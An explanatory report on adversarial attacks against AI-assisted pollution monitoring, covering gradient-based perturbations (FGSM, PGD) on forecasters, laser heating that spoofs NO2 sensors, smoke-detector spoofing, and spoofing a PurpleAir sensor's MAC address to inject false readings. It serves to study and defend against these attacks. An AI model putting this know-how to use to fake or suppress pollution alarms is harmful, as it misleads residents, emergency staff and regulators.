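# Adversarial attacks on AI systems that monitor the environment and detect pollution

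## How AI pollution monitoring works and where it can be deceived

Environmental agencies, companies and residents measure pollution with instruments that report automatically, and machine-learning models process a growing share of the data. The models correct readings from cheap sensors, forecast air and water quality, detect unusual emissions and search satellite images for gas plumes. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to its data that makes the output wrong. It can cause a false alarm, in which the system reports pollution or a breach of a limit that did not occur, or a missed detection, in which the system fails to report real pollution.

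The networks that could suffer such errors are large. China's environment ministry directly oversees more than 33,000 stations that monitor air, water, soil, noise and ecosystems, according to *Nation sets up comprehensive green tracker* (Hou, 2025). AI does not process data from all of them, but the ministry is adding it quickly. Coverage elsewhere is patchy. *Open Air Quality Data* (2026), a survey by OpenAQ, a nonprofit that hosts a public database of air measurements, found continuous government air monitoring in 67% of 198 countries. Nearly one billion people live in the 65 countries where the survey found no sign of such monitoring. In those countries, there may be no official instrument nearby to check a cheap sensor's readings against.

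### One reading, from sensor to decision

The PurpleAir sensor is a convenient example because researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have published nearly every step its data go through. It costs about $250 and measures PM2.5, the fine particles that smoke and exhaust put into the air, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* (Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 27 of these sensors with those from professional monitors at or near the same sites.

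Two identical laser counters inside the housing take turns every ten seconds and estimate particle mass from the light the particles scatter. A separate chip measures temperature and humidity. The device sends two-minute averages over Wi-Fi to a server. Barkjohn and colleagues combined these into hourly averages and dropped any hour with less than about three quarters of its readings. They kept each remaining hour only if the two counters agreed to within 5 µg/m³ or differed by less than 70%. This check removed 2.7% of the hours.

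Next comes the calibration function, the formula or model that turns a sensor's raw signal into a concentration. (Many instruments calibrate on board and transmit the finished number, so the order of the steps varies.) For all but extreme smoke, the PurpleAir formula is

PM2.5 = 0.524 × PA − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75

where PA is the raw particle reading and RH the relative humidity in percent. The formula roughly halves the raw value, since these sensors tend to read high. Humidity matters as well. A raw reading of 36 at 40% humidity becomes 21.2 µg/m³, and the same reading at 60% humidity becomes 19.4. Outdoor-work rules in California, Washington and Oregon, as Barkjohn and colleagues summarised them, begin to require protective steps at levels from 20.5 µg/m³ upwards. A wrong humidity value could therefore carry a reading across a line that matters while the particle counters work perfectly.

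The calibrated value then enters a model. On the public smoke map that EPA runs with the US Forest Service, the model can be as simple as a weighted average of the last 12 hours; elsewhere it is a neural network that forecasts the next three days. A threshold turns the model's output into a colour or an alarm, which people use to make decisions, such as whether to hold an outdoor sports practice, an example given by an EPA official. In February 2026, Philadelphia put 76 of its own sensors online, mounted on utility poles across the city. The health commissioner told reporters that during a fire the week before, "the monitor went off, and we knew right away" to inform the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly launches real-time public air quality monitoring network* (2026).

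A manipulated low-cost sensor can mislead residents and emergency staff, but it would not by itself put a city in breach of the law. EPA does not use data from these sensors for regulatory purposes, according to AirNow, the US government's air quality service. Philadelphia runs its new sensor network separately from the ten official sites that report to EPA. Legal consequences depend more on official stations and on continuous emission monitoring systems (CEMS), the instruments on a chimney or outlet that automatically report a plant's emissions.

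Someone could interfere at almost any point along this path. Heat can shift the output of some gas sensors, and a person with access to the connection or the server could alter the numbers after the sensor records them. The quality check offers limited protection because it compares two counters that sit in the same box and draw in the same air, so it cannot detect interference that affects both equally. It also helps an attacker who only wants to suppress readings. Hours that fail the check disappear from the data, as do hours with too many gaps, so a crude disturbance during a pollution episode could cause a missed detection without the attacker having to fake a convincing value.

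### What the models do

Calibration is the least visible use of learned models and probably the most widespread, since nearly every cheap sensor needs it. EPA's *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data*, updated in August 2026, lists the PurpleAir equation and a separate calibration model for sensors made by Clarity, which supplies Philadelphia's network. Both corrections run before the data reach the public map. The PurpleAir equation is about as simple as a learned model can be, with a few coefficients fitted to past comparisons with official monitors, but it runs at the same stage of data processing as a neural network would.

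Forecasting models take recent readings, usually with weather data, and predict concentrations hours or days ahead. China operates an early-warning platform for PM2.5 and ozone, and a ministry official put the accuracy of its 72-hour forecasts at over 75% (Ma, 2026, *AI Brings Disruptive Changes to Environmental Monitoring in China, Ministry Official Says*).

An anomaly detector learns normal readings and raises an alarm when new ones depart from them. Inspectors use the results as leads. According to Hou, the Chinese ministry's data models help identify 48 types of air pollution problem, including abnormal emissions from major sources, and the share of leads that proved accurate rose from 40% to over 85%. Leads from these models and other remote tools, such as drones and infrared cameras, had helped uncover 260,000 violations in under five years.

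Image analysis looks for smoke, spills or gas plumes in pictures from cameras, drones and satellites. The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System uses more than 30 satellite instruments and has analysed over 1.3 million observations since 2023. AI-assisted workflows identified 80–85% of confirmed detections before expert review, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026). Bloomberg Philanthropies reported in June 2026 that the system had sent more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries.

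Analysts check every methane detection that the AI flags before anyone receives a notice, which is a good safeguard against false alarms. It does much less about missed detections, because analysts have nothing to review when the model misses a plume. People evidently still find some of these plumes by other means, since the AI's share is below 100%, but no one can review more than a million observations by hand.

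### Who would want a wrong answer

A factory operator who discharges more than a permit allows has a motive to keep monitoring systems from detecting pollution. So does a local official whose promotion depends on meeting an air quality target, and falsified monitoring data in China shows that people do act on such motives. Unlike most attackers in computer security, these operators and officials may own the instrument, employ the person who maintains it, or control the ground it stands on.

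A competitor would want to trigger a false alarm at a rival's plant, which could bring an inspection or a temporary shutdown. Even if investigators later dismissed the alarm, the rival would lose time and reputation.

A hostile state could use false alarms to disrupt traffic, schools or industry, or cause a missed detection to delay the response to a real release. The closest research is on weather forecasting. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) tests whether an attacker who can manipulate data from a single polar-orbiting satellite can make a model predict extreme events that do not exist. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) gives the example of an adversary who fabricates a hot spell to trigger heat alerts. Neither paper concerns pollution, but an attacker with the same aim could fabricate a smog episode.

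Pranksters need the fewest resources, since anyone can buy a low-cost sensor and put it online. AirNow acknowledged in 2020 that EPA had little information about how close such sensors are to pollution sources or how their owners maintain them. A sensor beside a barbecue correctly measures the smoke there, but the map creates a false alarm when it presents that reading as the air quality of the whole neighbourhood.

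### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

A widely used taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack manipulates the inputs of a model already trained and in use. A poisoning attack manipulates the data engineers use to train or recalibrate it. The two are harder to separate in pollution monitoring than in most applications because operators repeatedly recalibrate sensors on recent data, so a false reading that misleads the model today may be part of its training set next month.

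Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attacker doesn't, and can at most query the model by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between. The PurpleAir formula above was published in a journal with all its coefficients, so anyone who reads the article has white-box knowledge of it. The UN's methane observatory is also making key datasets and code openly available, which helps science and countries that cannot build their own tools, but also brings attackers closer to white-box knowledge.

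An attacker without such access has two main options. The first is to query the target many times and use its outputs to work out which input changes have the most effect. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can make that many quickly against a cloud service that responds in milliseconds, but 1,000 trials would take about six weeks against a forecast that appears once an hour and accepts only readings from real stations. The second option relies on transferability, the degree to which a perturbation built against one model also fools another. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, which for air quality is often public, builds the attack on the substitute and uses it on the target.

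An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input chosen to make its output wrong, usually kept small enough to look normal. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to each input value. With a budget of 1 µg/m³, a reading of 30 can become anything from 29 to 31. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested attacks on general-purpose forecasting models, using data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. They argued that this budget alone is not enough for a series of readings, so they also limited the share of readings the attacker could change. By default they changed the most recent readings, because they had found that forecasts were most sensitive to those. This second limit is often the realistic one for a sensor network, because a person standing next to one station can change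 its readings a great deal but cannot change those of any other station.

Real attackers may not use optimised perturbations. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Phishing detection is very different from air monitoring, but the finding suggests that the methods below, which measure how badly a model can fail, are a poor guide to what a polluter would do.

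### How small changes add up

Most published tests build their perturbations from the model's gradient. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, such as a list of hourly readings, and x′ is the manipulated one. θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct output, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓ L shows how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Every reading therefore moves up or down by ε, whichever increases the loss.

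Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here xₖ is the manipulated input after k steps. The step size α is normally smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range, x − ε to x + ε, to the nearest edge. PGD improves on FGSM by recomputing the gradient at every new position. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and ended at nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used small pictures of digits and objects, but PGD has remained the usual benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues ran it for 300 steps against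 forecasting models in 2025.

To produce a particular false result, such as a forecast that stays below the alarm level, an attacker lowers the loss against that result instead of raising the loss against the correct answer.

Suppose a simple model forecasts tomorrow's PM2.5 as a constant plus the last 24 hourly readings, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05. The model predicts 36 µg/m³, and an alarm sounds at 35. An attacker who can change each reading by 1 µg/m³ lowers the readings with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. This lowers the forecast by 24 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.2 µg/m³, to 34.8, so the alarm does not sound.

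If each reading instead moves up or down at random by the same 1 µg/m³, as sensor noise might cause, most of the changes cancel. The forecast typically moves by about 0.25 (0.05 × √24), and the alarm sounds as it should. Only 25 of the roughly 16.8 million possible patterns of ups and downs bring the forecast below 35. A system can therefore work reliably for years under ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate change no larger than that noise.

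Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this to a linear model with n inputs whose weights average m in size, where the worst change within the budget shifts the output by ε·m·n. The effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. A deliberate change is therefore about five times as strong as a random one with 24 readings, and about a hundred times as strong with 10,000 inputs, the size of a small image. This is one reason to expect models that process images or large grids of stations to be easier to fool than a formula with two inputs.

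The example does not fully describe neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks fail because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim and found significant non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, with more of it in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The attack still works on these networks, but the simple sum no longer predicts how far the output will move.

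PGD is not always the most damaging attack. TimeMoE, one of the forecasters that Zhang and colleagues tested, held up fairly well against PGD, probably because it switches between sub-networks internally, which disrupts the gradient. An attack that used only queries did more damage to TimeMoE on all eight datasets. A monitoring model that has withstood only PGD may therefore have a gradient that is hard to use and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

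### Why average error does not count alarms

Studies of forecasting models mostly report average error, such as the mean absolute difference between forecast and measurement. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of their attacks with two versions of average error and a score for probabilistic forecasts. These figures show that a model has become less accurate, but not whether anyone would have received a wrong warning.

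In the invented forecaster, an attacker with a budget of 1 µg/m³ can suppress an alarm only when the forecast is between 35 and 36.2 µg/m³, and can cause a false one only when it is between 33.8 and 35. If 50 hours in a year fall in the upper band and a real breach follows each time, an attacker who strikes only in those hours suppresses 50 correct alarms. Spread over the year's 8,760 hours, these changes add at most 0.007 µg/m³ to the average error, too little to show in any published table. A less selective attacker who pushed forecasts from 5 to 15 µg/m³ all summer would raise the average error far more but cause no wrong alarms, because both values are below the threshold of 35.

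The same gap can appear without an attacker. Mehr News Agency's *فناوریهای هوشمند در مسیر هوای پاک*, a Persian-language report from November 2026, describes TransNet, a PM2.5 forecaster tested on 170 stations in South Korea. Its average error one hour ahead was 2.60 µg/m³, compared with 4.27 for a rival model. But the rival was better at recognising some of the severe pollution episodes that warning systems are meant to catch.

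Barkjohn and colleagues went further than most by checking the categories that the public sees. The corrected PurpleAir data gave the right air quality category 94% of the time, and in 77% of the mismatches the sensor and the official monitor were within 5 µg/m³ of each other. Errors that small seem minor in an average, but they changed the colour on the map. When the air was "Hazardous", the worst category, the sensors rated it too low 12% of the time. That category made up only 0.6% of the data, so these errors barely affect the overall score.

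Official accuracy figures similarly omit missed violations. If 85% of the Chinese ministry's leads are accurate, up to 15% are false alarms, but the figure doesn't show how many violations produced no lead. To judge an attack on an alarm system, one needs to know how many real breaches it missed and how many false alarms it raised at a stated threshold, both before and after the manipulation. Error rates can also mislead, because breaches are rare. If the air exceeds the limit in 1% of the hours in a year, a model that wrongly sounds the alarm in just 1% of the clean hours produces about 87 false alarms, about as many as there are hours with real breaches.

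## Making a pollution sensor misread the air

An attacker can falsify a pollution reading at the sensor itself, before the data reach any model. Sensor spoofing means using a physical signal such as heat, light or sound to make a sensor report a false value. The attacker needs no password, and the false value is processed as a genuine measurement at every later step. For air pollution sensors, the published evidence comes almost entirely from one small experiment with heat.

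### Why gas sensors need a temperature correction

Low-cost sensors for nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a gas from engines and furnaces that irritates the lungs, usually contain an electrochemical cell. The gas reacts at an electrode and produces a small current, which the electronics convert to a voltage. At a constant temperature, the voltage rises linearly with the NO2 concentration. But temperature also affects the reaction, so the voltage can change even when the concentration doesn't. Manufacturers therefore include a thermometer and correct the reading for temperature.

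Morand, Boubrima and colleagues (2024), in *HeatPulse*, tested whether someone could exploit this correction. Following the cell manufacturer's guidelines, they used this calibration function:

P = (V − V₀ − (T − Tref) · Tfactor) / Vsens

V is the voltage from the gas cell in millivolts, and V₀ is the voltage it produces in air without NO2. Both the gas and the temperature affect the difference between them. T is the temperature at the separate thermometer, Tref is 25 °C, and Tfactor is the change in voltage for each degree. The formula multiplies the difference between T and Tref by Tfactor to estimate how much of the voltage comes from temperature, then subtracts that amount. It divides the remaining voltage by Vsens, the number of millivolts per part per billion (ppb) of NO2, to get the concentration, P.

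The weak point is that V depends on the temperature of the gas cell, while T comes from a different component. In ordinary weather the two warm and cool together. If someone heats only the cell, V changes but T does not, and the formula leaves an error of

(Tcell − T) · Tfactor / Vsens

A hypothetical sensor has V₀ = 230 mV, Vsens = 0.3 mV per ppb and Tfactor = −0.02 mV per degree. At 25 °C and 15 ppb of NO2, the cell produces 234.5 mV and the formula gives 15 ppb. If the whole device warms to 40 °C, the voltage drops to 234.2 mV, but the formula adds back 0.3 mV and still gives 15 ppb. If only the cell warms to 40 °C, the voltage drops by the same amount, but the thermometer still shows 25 °C, so the formula adds nothing and gives 14 ppb.

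This explains only the error at a steady temperature. The formula has no term for how quickly the temperature changes, which mattered far more in the experiment.

### The experiment in Lyon

Morand and colleagues built their own sensor from a commercial NO2 cell and a chip that measures temperature and humidity. They aimed a modified laser pointer at the cell from 30 cm away. Without the laser, the sensor's readings stayed within a normalised error of 10% of those from a commercial miniature NO2 sensor used as the reference. They ran the tests in May and June 2024, in an air-conditioned laboratory with about 5 ppb of NO2 and on a campus field with about 15 ppb.

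To measure the laser's heating, the team first pointed it at a bare thermometer chip. The chip warmed from 26.2 to 40.5 °C in one minute and peaked at 41.9 °C after three. A gas cell probably warmed less because it is much larger than the heat-sensitive part of such a chip.

They then heated the gas cell indoors for 20 minutes. Within the first minute, the reading rose to about 15 ppb above the reference. It soon fell and stayed about 1 ppb too low for the rest of the heating. When they turned the laser off, the reading dropped within a minute to about 15 ppb below the reference. The device's own thermometer showed around 26 °C throughout. Outdoors, the reading followed the same pattern but rose by only 11 ppb and later dropped by 9 ppb. The team attributed the weaker effect to the laser light propagating less efficiently.

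The two large swings are convincing because they are several times the sensor's usual error and appear both indoors and outdoors. According to the paper, the cell's manufacturer describes this response to sudden temperature changes. The thermometer's position is therefore only part of the problem. If the thermometer had warmed with the cell, the formula would have corrected the steady error but left most of the swings, although the data would still have shown the sudden jump in temperature.

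The steady error of −1 ppb is weaker evidence. It equals the smallest change the device could resolve, the room temperature drifted by up to two degrees, and the reference was also a miniature sensor with its own errors. The paper also doesn't report how much the results varied between runs.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to products on the market. The cell has a second electrode that the polluted air does not reach, and a calibration function can use that electrode's signal to remove background effects. Morand and colleagues left the signal out because the second electrode reacts differently to temperature and ages differently. A product that uses both signals might cancel some of the false swing or add a new error.

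The experiment used a fixed formula, and no one appears to have repeated the test with a learned calibration model. A neural network given the same voltage and temperature readings would normally be trained on data from ordinary weather, in which the cell and the thermometer warm together, so it would have no examples of a hot cell beside a cool thermometer. It might still do better than the formula if it also received the previous few minutes of readings, because the swings have a distinctive shape.

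### Whether 15 ppb is enough to break a limit

European Union law limits the hourly average of NO2 to 200 µg/m³, about 105 ppb, and allows a site to exceed that limit for up to 18 hours a year. The annual limit is 40 µg/m³, about 21 ppb. From 2030, the annual limit halves, the number of hours allowed above the hourly limit falls to three, and a new daily limit of 50 µg/m³, about 26 ppb, takes effect. The United States has an hourly standard of 100 ppb, which regulators assess over three years.

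A sensor that read 15 ppb too high for a whole hour would cross the EU's hourly limit only if the true level was already between 90 and 105 ppb. The attack on the Lyon campus raised the reading from about 15 to 26 ppb, which is still only a quarter of the limit.

The false peak also lasted less than an hour. The table assumes that the reading stays 15 ppb too high for five minutes and is correct for the rest of the period.

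| Limit | Level in ppb | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| EU, hourly | 105 | +1.25 ppb |
| US, hourly | 100 | +1.25 ppb |
| EU, daily (from 2030) | 26 | +0.05 ppb |
| EU, annual | 21 (10.5 from 2030) | +0.0001 ppb |

Such a peak would matter only if that hour's level were already within about 1 ppb of the limit, and one extra hour over the limit is not by itself a breach. Repeated heating would not help an attacker much either, because each rise is followed by a drop of similar size and the two largely cancel in the average.

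Morand and colleagues suggest that the small steady error could keep readings within a legal limit, which is possible in theory. A site with a true annual average of 21.5 ppb would appear to comply if its sensor read 1 ppb low all year, and from 2030 an error of that size will be almost a tenth of the annual limit. But the attacker would have to aim a laser at the cell for most of the year, and the equipment's battery lasted a little over 20 hours. Authorities also judge compliance mainly from official stations, which use different instruments.

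The attack is more plausible against an alarm that responds to readings from the last minute or two. Suppose a factory sets such an alarm at 25 ppb. The outdoor peak in Lyon would have set it off, while an alarm based on hourly averages would not have gone off. Averaging therefore protects well against this attack, but it also delays the warning of a real leak.

Hiding pollution is harder than faking it. The reading drops sharply only when a heated cell cools, and heating the cell raises the reading by about as much. An attacker who started during a pollution episode would therefore make an alarm more likely at first. The drop is also brief, so it could hide a short release of gas but not an afternoon of smog.

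### How far away the attacker can stand

Morand and colleagues describe the attack as long-range and envisage an attacker on foot or a drone carrying the laser, but their tests support a range of 30 cm. They write that a stronger laser could work from farther away, and that in the laboratory the size of the error depended on distance and laser power, but they give no measurements for this. At 20 metres, an attacker would also have to keep the beam on a small target for minutes, with a clear view of a cell that many outdoor devices protect inside a housing.

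An attacker within 30 cm of a sensor could usually just touch it. The laser leaves no mark, but cruder methods also work at that distance, such as spraying water on the sensor, as people have done to official air monitors in China. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on sensors, that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack and may exaggerate how practical it is. HeatPulse's short range fits that description, but the test was otherwise fairly realistic, since the equipment was cheap and portable and the team also tried it outdoors.

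The paper reports no test results for its countermeasures. One is to enclose the gas cell and the thermometer together and use a fan to move air through the enclosure, so that an unnatural temperature change reaches both. This would cost more, use more power and make the sensor slower to detect a short burst of pollution. The team also proposed comparing neighbouring sensors, and said it was working on a machine-learning filter that would detect the electrical pattern of a heat attack and remove it.

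The filter would need careful testing, because NO2 beside a busy road can also rise quickly. If the filter mistook a real plume for heat, the system would miss the pollution, an outcome the attack itself struggles to produce. The researchers do not appear to have published results for the filter. *News and Updates*, the web page of a research group that worked on HeatPulse, lists a runner-up award for the paper at a December 2024 workshop, and its entries for the next few months are about audio eavesdropping and wireless communication.

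Similar defences exist for other sensors. The University of Florida (2026) reported that its researchers had developed signal processing for thermal cameras that detects and excludes readings from suspicious heat sources in real time. This required changes to the cameras' internal algorithms, and the owner of a cheap gas sensor usually cannot make such changes to the sensor. An attacker could also reach the calibration function through the temperature sensor. Radio signals can induce a current in its wires and change its reading, and *Ripple*, by Rezaee, Köhler and Rasmussen, presents software that detects this in drones without extra hardware. In a gas sensor, a false temperature would enter the formula directly as T, but with a Tfactor as small as in the invented example, an error of 15 degrees would change the result by only 1 ppb.

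### What smoke detectors add

Researchers have studied spoofing much more thoroughly in fire safety. In *The System That Cried Wolf*, Shin, Noh and colleagues (2020) attacked two commercial smoke detectors of the kind used in airports and other large spaces. These detectors send pulses of infrared light across the space and measure how much returns. Smoke blocks some of the light, and the alarm sounds when the returning signal becomes too weak.

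The team caused false alarms in both products with a strong infrared light that saturated the receiver. The receiver was already at its maximum output, so it could no longer register the returning pulses, and the detector could not distinguish this from smoke. The team also suppressed real alarms by sending extra light in time with the detector's own pulses to replace the light that smoke had blocked. To simulate smoke, they used mist from a humidifier for one product and partly covered the reflector with cardboard for the other, a method the manufacturer's manual recommends.

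Shin and colleagues also calculated their longest range, finding that an attacker 100 metres away could set off one of the detectors up to 12 metres above the floor, but they did not demonstrate the attack at that distance. Their evidence is otherwise broader than the Lyon study's. They tested finished products from two manufacturers, showed both kinds of error, and found no defence against either attack in the documentation of 16 products from eight vendors.

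They also built and tested a prototype defence. It raises a security alarm if it receives too much light while its own beam is off, which reveals saturation, or more light than expected while the beam is on, which reveals added pulses. It recognised simulated smoke and both attacks. During the suppression attack, the fire alarm still went silent, but the security alarm sounded.

In a real building, that warning might not get through. Most of the products used wiring that reports every fault in the same way, so an attack and a dirty lens would look the same on the control panel. Pollution networks have a similar problem, because someone who later sees a missing hour of PurpleAir data on the map cannot tell whether the cause was a spider, a weak Wi-Fi signal or a laser attack.

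*Lightbox* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) defends light-based sensors by checking the spectrum of incoming light rather than its brightness. Even two lamps of the same model emit slightly different mixtures of wavelengths because of manufacturing variations. Lightbox learns the spectrum of the sensor's own lamp and treats any other light as a possible attack. It detected attacks with more than 99% accuracy, whether the attacker saturated the sensor, used simple spoofing, or combined a few lamps to imitate the original.

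These results apply only partly to pollution monitoring. A beam smoke detector has to leave its light path open, whereas the laser counters in cheap PM2.5 sensors measure light inside a small dark chamber into which a fan draws the air. The nearest equivalent to the smoke detector in pollution monitoring is the open-path analyser, which some refineries use along their fences to measure gases with a beam across the open air. No attack on one appears to have been published.

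### Which instruments researchers have tested

Xiao and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for weaknesses that no one has tried to exploit. A sensor is designed so that its reading depends on a physical quantity in a particular way. They call any other relationship that produces a reading out-of-band. Out-of-band signals are either out-of-range or cross-field. An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor expects but too strong or at the wrong frequency, like the light that saturated the smoke detectors. A cross-field signal is a different physical kind, like heat on a gas cell. The extra pulses that suppressed the smoke alarm were neither, because they were the right kind of light at a normal strength. A design that blocks only out-of-band signals would let them through.

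The review says no attack has yet directly used heat as a cross-field signal, because heat is hard to send over long distances and rarely changes a component's temperature quickly. It does not cite HeatPulse, which had done this the year before. In the Lyon tests, about 90% of the warming happened within a minute, so heating is evidently fast enough for an attack. Distance is still a problem for heat, whereas the review reports that laser attacks on microphones have worked from 25 metres.

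The electrochemical cell is the only type of pollution instrument with a published spoofing test, and that test covered one model for one gas. Cells for carbon monoxide, ozone and sulphur dioxide work on similar principles and also need temperature corrections, but spoofing them could cause errors of a different size or even in the opposite direction.

Optical particle counters appear to be untested, although they are the most common sensors on public maps. They have a comparable weakness in their humidity correction. When Morand and colleagues heated their thermometer chip, its humidity reading fell, as expected. If a humidity chip in a PurpleAir warmed by the same 14 degrees, a reading of 60% would drop to about 27%, and the published formula would then raise the PM2.5 value by about 2.8 µg/m³. That increase would matter only near a category boundary, and it is small compared with the sensors'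 margin of error. *Modeling Urban Air Quality Using Taxis as Sensors* (2025), which measured pollution from taxi roofs, lists a margin of ±15 µg/m³ for its laser sensor at levels up to 100 µg/m³.

Official stations use reference analysers, which also appear to lack published spoofing tests. Most measure NO2 by detecting light from a chemical reaction inside a closed instrument, which sits in a temperature-controlled cabin. A laser pointer outside would not reach the sensitive parts. But the air inlet has to stay open, and someone who changes the air in front of it can cause a false result even when the instrument works perfectly.

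Routine quality tests would not reveal most of these weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues point out that sensor testing focuses on how accurately a sensor measures the signals it was built for. The usual test of a cheap pollution sensor is to run it beside an official monitor for weeks or months. This shows how summer heat and winter damp affect its readings, but nothing during the test will heat the gas cell without also heating the thermometer.

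## Falsifying readings between the sensor and the model

An attacker can change a sensor's readings on their way to the model without tampering with the sensor. A low-cost monitor usually sends its data over a home Wi-Fi network and the public internet to a company's server, and the model uses whatever data the server accepts. The main evidence that such an attack can work comes from 2018, when researchers made clean air in Florida look unhealthy on a public map.

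### What the server has to check

*A Unified View of IoT And CPS Security and Privacy* (Fu, 2022) describes a typical monitor, in which a small processor reads a particle counter over a wire and sends the readings to a server. The server receives no other information about the air or the device, so it depends on those messages being trustworthy.

*Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) names authenticity, integrity and freshness as the properties to check. A reading must come from a genuine sensor, be unaltered and be recent. Freshness is easy to overlook. Suppose a sensor correctly reports 8 µg/m³ on a clean Sunday, and someone records the message and resends it during Monday's smog. The message is genuine and unaltered, but the pollution map wrongly shows clean air on Monday.

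A digital signature protects a message's authenticity and integrity. The device uses a secret number, its private key, to compute a signature for each message, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes a reading from 40 to 10, the signature no longer matches, and nobody can compute a new one without the private key. To prevent replay, the device adds the time or a running number to each message before signing it, and the server rejects messages that are too old or that it has already received.

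Encryption makes a message unreadable in transit. Most of these readings end up on a public map, so keeping them secret matters little, but a message may also contain an identifier or password that an eavesdropper could reuse. TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts a connection and detects altered or repeated messages on it. In ordinary use, though, only the server proves its identity. *Building a Low-Cost and State-of-the-Art IoT Security Hands-On Laboratory* (Pearson, Luo and colleagues, 2020) calls mutual authentication, in which the device also proves its identity, critical for any system of connected devices.

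A Wi-Fi password does not fully protect readings on their way from the sensor to the model. UC Riverside (2026) reported flaws that let an attacker intercept another user's traffic even on enterprise networks. Wi-Fi encryption also ends at the router, so it does not cover most of the route.

### The 2018 analysis of PurpleAir

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security and Data Integrity of Low-Cost Sensor Networks*, published what they believed was the first security analysis of a connected air quality network. They called the company "a.com", but Pearson and colleagues later identified it as PurpleAir. The team bought sensors, recorded their traffic with the company's servers and found three weaknesses:

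- The messages were unencrypted.
- Authentication was weak. The company's server identified a sensor only by its MAC address, a hardware number that Wi-Fi devices transmit openly.
- The server had no way to detect that someone had altered a reading.

A second server, which drew the charts, did require secret keys. But the first server replied with the correct keys if it received a message with a valid MAC address and the wrong keys.

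In the first experiment, the team altered messages between its own sensor and the servers. The true air quality index was around 0, but the map showed 151, the lowest value in the US category "Unhealthy". The false readings formed a steady line on the chart because no real readings reached the servers.

The second experiment required no access to the sensor. A program sent false readings under the sensor's MAC address while the real device continued to report. The servers accepted both and averaged them over ten minutes. When the program sent data as often as the sensor, the index fluctuated and stayed below 151. When it sent data more often, the false readings dominated the average and the index settled at 151. A limit on how often one sensor may report would have been a simple obstacle, but the servers evidently had none.

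The attacker needs the sensor's MAC address for this, which was not hard to get. A laptop in a car near a volunteer's home picked up the sensor's address in about six seconds on average over 30 trials. The company's server also revealed whether an address belonged to a registered sensor and, if so, where that sensor was. Luo and colleagues estimated that someone could check all roughly 400 million plausible addresses in about a day, using around $1,000 of rented computing.

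The team did not run that search, so their conclusion that an attacker could impersonate any sensor in the network is based on successful attacks on a few sensors and a calculation. The conclusion is still convincing, because the attacks used nothing specific to those sensors. The claim that owners would hardly notice is weaker, because the team didn't test it on any owners.

Comparing a sensor's two laser counters would not expose a forger, who can invent matching values for both. Registration was better protected because the company accepted a new sensor only with the email address used to buy it, which made it harder to add invented sensors to the map. This check did not stop attackers from impersonating existing sensors, and a buyer could still register a real sensor at a false location.

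In 2019, Gao, Luo and colleagues showed in *Microcontroller Based IoT System Firmware Security* that an attacker could also replace the software on a PurpleAir device. The device verified neither the server that supplied its updates nor the updates themselves. Anyone who could reach an outdoor unit could also change its software by cable. Secure messages alone would not solve this problem, because a device with replaced software sends false readings under its real identity.

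### What has changed since

Luo and colleagues notified PurpleAir and were working with the company on a fix when they published. Gao and colleagues also described the company as cooperative. PurpleAir does not appear to have published a full account of what it changed, and no one seems to have repeated the tests.

The available evidence suggests a partial fix. In *Firmware updates should be downloaded securely*, a PurpleAir forum thread whose last reply dates from March 2024, a user reported that the device's logs showed encrypted uploads of readings but unencrypted downloads of software updates. A reply, apparently from staff, said that older sensors needed unencrypted downloads and that the company could look into a secure option. Nobody answered a question about whether the sensor checks if a download has been altered. PurpleAir says that updates can come only from its own server, at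 the sensor's request. This protects the sensor only if it can verify the server's identity, which it could not do in 2019.

Encrypting uploads makes messages much harder to read or alter in transit, as long as the sensor checks the server's identity. Encryption alone does not prevent impersonation, because a fake sensor can also open an encrypted connection. It is not publicly known whether PurpleAir's server now requires each device to prove its identity.

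Old hardware limits security on other networks too. TSI's *BlueSky FAQs Accessing Data* describes a connection that uses TLS 1.2 by default but can fall back to versions 1.1 and 1.0, which internet standards bodies retired in 2021. In March 2024, some community-built sensors could not accept a new security certificate, and aqi.eco, a website that displays their data, suggested switching off HTTPS, which kept the data flowing but removed the protection. By contrast, Kaiterra, which also sells air monitors, requires at least TLS 1.2 for all traffic through its programming interface.

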